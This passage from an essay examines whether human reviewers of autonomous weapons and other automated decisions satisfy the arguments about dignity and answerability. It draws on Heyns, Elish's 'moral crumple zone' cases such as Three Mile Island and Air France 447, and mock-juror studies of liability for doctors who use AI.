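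Heyns objects partly to when the decision is made. Whoever programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon decides in advance, for imagined situations, whom it will kill. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which human rights bodies reject because it prevents the judge from considering the individual defendant. He also argues that a human attacker provides a second barrier in addition to the law, because the attacker may decide that a lawful attack is still wrong. In December 1943, the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a crippled American bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. People facing an autonomous weapon cannot hope for this, and Heyns thinks losing that hope harms their dignity even if few human attackers show such restraint.

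Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called machine targeting of people "a moral line that we must not cross", in an appeal quoted by *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Governments have not yet agreed on binding rules, and in November 2026 they gave their experts two more years to work on them, according to Anews.

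In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a Red Cross blog post written in a personal capacity, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop disputes the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. She argues that if dignity rests on our ability to choose how we live, every weapon that kills us violates it, including a missile guided by a person. If dignity is instead a high rank that lower beings must respect, being killed by a virus would violate it too, which Pop finds implausible. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) makes the more general objection that those who want a ban have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity.

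Heyns's second barrier comes closer than most candidates to separating autonomous weapons from those under human control, because a soldier can hold fire for reasons the law does not require. But a crew that bombs a map reference from high altitude offers the people below almost as little chance of mercy as an autonomous weapon does. The difference therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and some weapons under human control also leave little chance of mercy.

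Another reply is that the weapon does not decide anything. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) attributes this view to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller and answers that the weapon still deserves scrutiny because it transforms the role of the human decision-maker. That seems right, because Heyns's objection to settling deaths in advance applies to the person who activates the weapon, whether or not we call the process inside it a decision.

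The hardest objection for Heyns concerns the people autonomous weapons would spare. Suppose that in a campaign, strikes directed by people would kill twelve civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill eight. A ban would mean four more civilian deaths. Those four have a much stronger interest in staying alive than in having a human attacker. The manner of killing matters most to enemy fighters, who would die lawfully in either case, and even they might prefer a quick death. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that weapons precise enough to prevent a slow and painful death could better respect dignity. Heyns replies that restrictions on force are not simply a matter of numbers, but he doesn't explain why the four civilians should die to uphold them.

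It is uncertain whether there are four such civilians. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues against the critics but agrees that optimistic forecasts usually come from companies with a financial interest in the weapons. Campaigners could therefore base their case on the weapons' poor accuracy. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer advise putting dignity first instead of relying on accuracy, because the accuracy objection would no longer apply once a weapon could tell civilians from fighters.

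The choice between dignity and accuracy is also less stark if a person reviews the weapon's proposed strikes and can only cancel them. Cancelling cannot add a wrong strike, so it might reduce the eight civilian deaths and would not directly increase them, and the person could still show mercy. The drawbacks would be delay and the loss of some strikes that would have stopped an attack. Against an incoming missile, there may be no time to cancel.

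### Which reviewers would satisfy these arguments

Suppose software proposes a strike on a man in a lorry, and there are three possible reviewers. The first is in the control room and her name goes on the order, but she cannot stop the strike. The second can stop it, but sees only a map reference and a score. The third can stop it, and has the video, the intelligence reports and enough time to study them.

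| What the argument calls for | Present only | Can refuse, but sees only a score | Can refuse and examines the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acceptable basis (Weizenbaum) | No | No, she adopts the machine's basis | Yes, if she forms her own reasons |
| Someone to answer for this strike | No | Only for trusting the score | Yes |
| A judge open to being judged | In form | In form | Yes, if she could face similar treatment |
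| A human decision to kill (dignity) | No | Partly, since she could show mercy | Yes |

The first reviewer seems able to provide only reciprocity, because it depends on who she is. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value reciprocity for its effect on judging, and she does not judge. If a court kept a human judge to sign an AI system's sentences, the judge could herself be a defendant, but that vulnerability would not affect anyone's sentence.

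The second reviewer has real power to refuse but no good reason to refuse one target rather than another. She could spare the man in the lorry only by refusing at random or refusing everything. A reviewer who has the video but must approve a target every twenty seconds is in much the same position.

Heyns is less clear about how closely the person must look. He says that someone must apply their mind at some level, though not necessarily to every release of force. A commander who studied the area and approved the whole attack might therefore have done enough. But Heyns also argues that a mandatory death penalty is wrong because nobody considers the individual, and the commander has not considered the man in the lorry either. If the comparison holds, dignity requires a person to examine each case, and very few modern attacks would meet that standard.

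### The moral crumple zone

The answerability argument calls for a person who can take responsibility, and an organisation can appear to meet it by putting someone's name on each decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a person, as the human operator nearest to an automated system, may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

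One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. The presidential commission described these wider problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, and newspapers blamed the operators.

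Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it brought the warning back each time. All 228 people on board died. Many American reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

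US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, however much of the flight the software controls. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. So when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under the rules. Elish objects that control has spread among many people and machines while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. She does not oppose automation, which she notes has made flying much safer.

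The same thing can happen to a reviewer, which makes the answerability argument count against badly designed review. The argument assumes that people can fairly answer only for what they could know and change, which is why the responsibility gap seemed to be a problem. A reviewer without the information or the power to refuse cannot fairly answer for the outcome, so she leaves the gap open. She may also make it harder to close, because her name is in the log and an inquiry may stop with her. As Green warned, her presence can let the agency and its supplier avoid answering for the harm.

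Blaming a person does not always make them a crumple zone. The detectives who arrested people after a false face match usually had days to check an alibi and the authority to do it. An airport officer with four seconds per alert did not have enough time to check and, in some versions of the example, did not have the picture either. The backup driver of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 seems to fall between these cases. Police said she had been streaming a television show. But the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and running that software had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which could have braked in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

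Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Elish also points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. A practical safeguard, then, may be to establish what the operator could see and do before announcing a cause.

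Experiments with mock jurors suggest that blame also depends on whether a reviewer follows the machine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants were more lenient if the doctor had given standard care or had followed the AI's advice. They therefore judged a doctor who gave standard care against the AI's advice less leniently than one who gave it on the AI's advice. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if software had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without software.

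These were short descriptions of invented cases, and a real jury would hear experts from both sides. But expecting this pattern is enough to affect reviewers. A doctor will seldom hear again about a false alarm they rightly dismissed, but wrongly dismissing a true one leaves a record that the machine was right. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study had the same legal worry about dismissing the software's marks. An employer that wants reviewers to use their power to refuse has to protect those who refuse for good reasons but turn out to be wrong.
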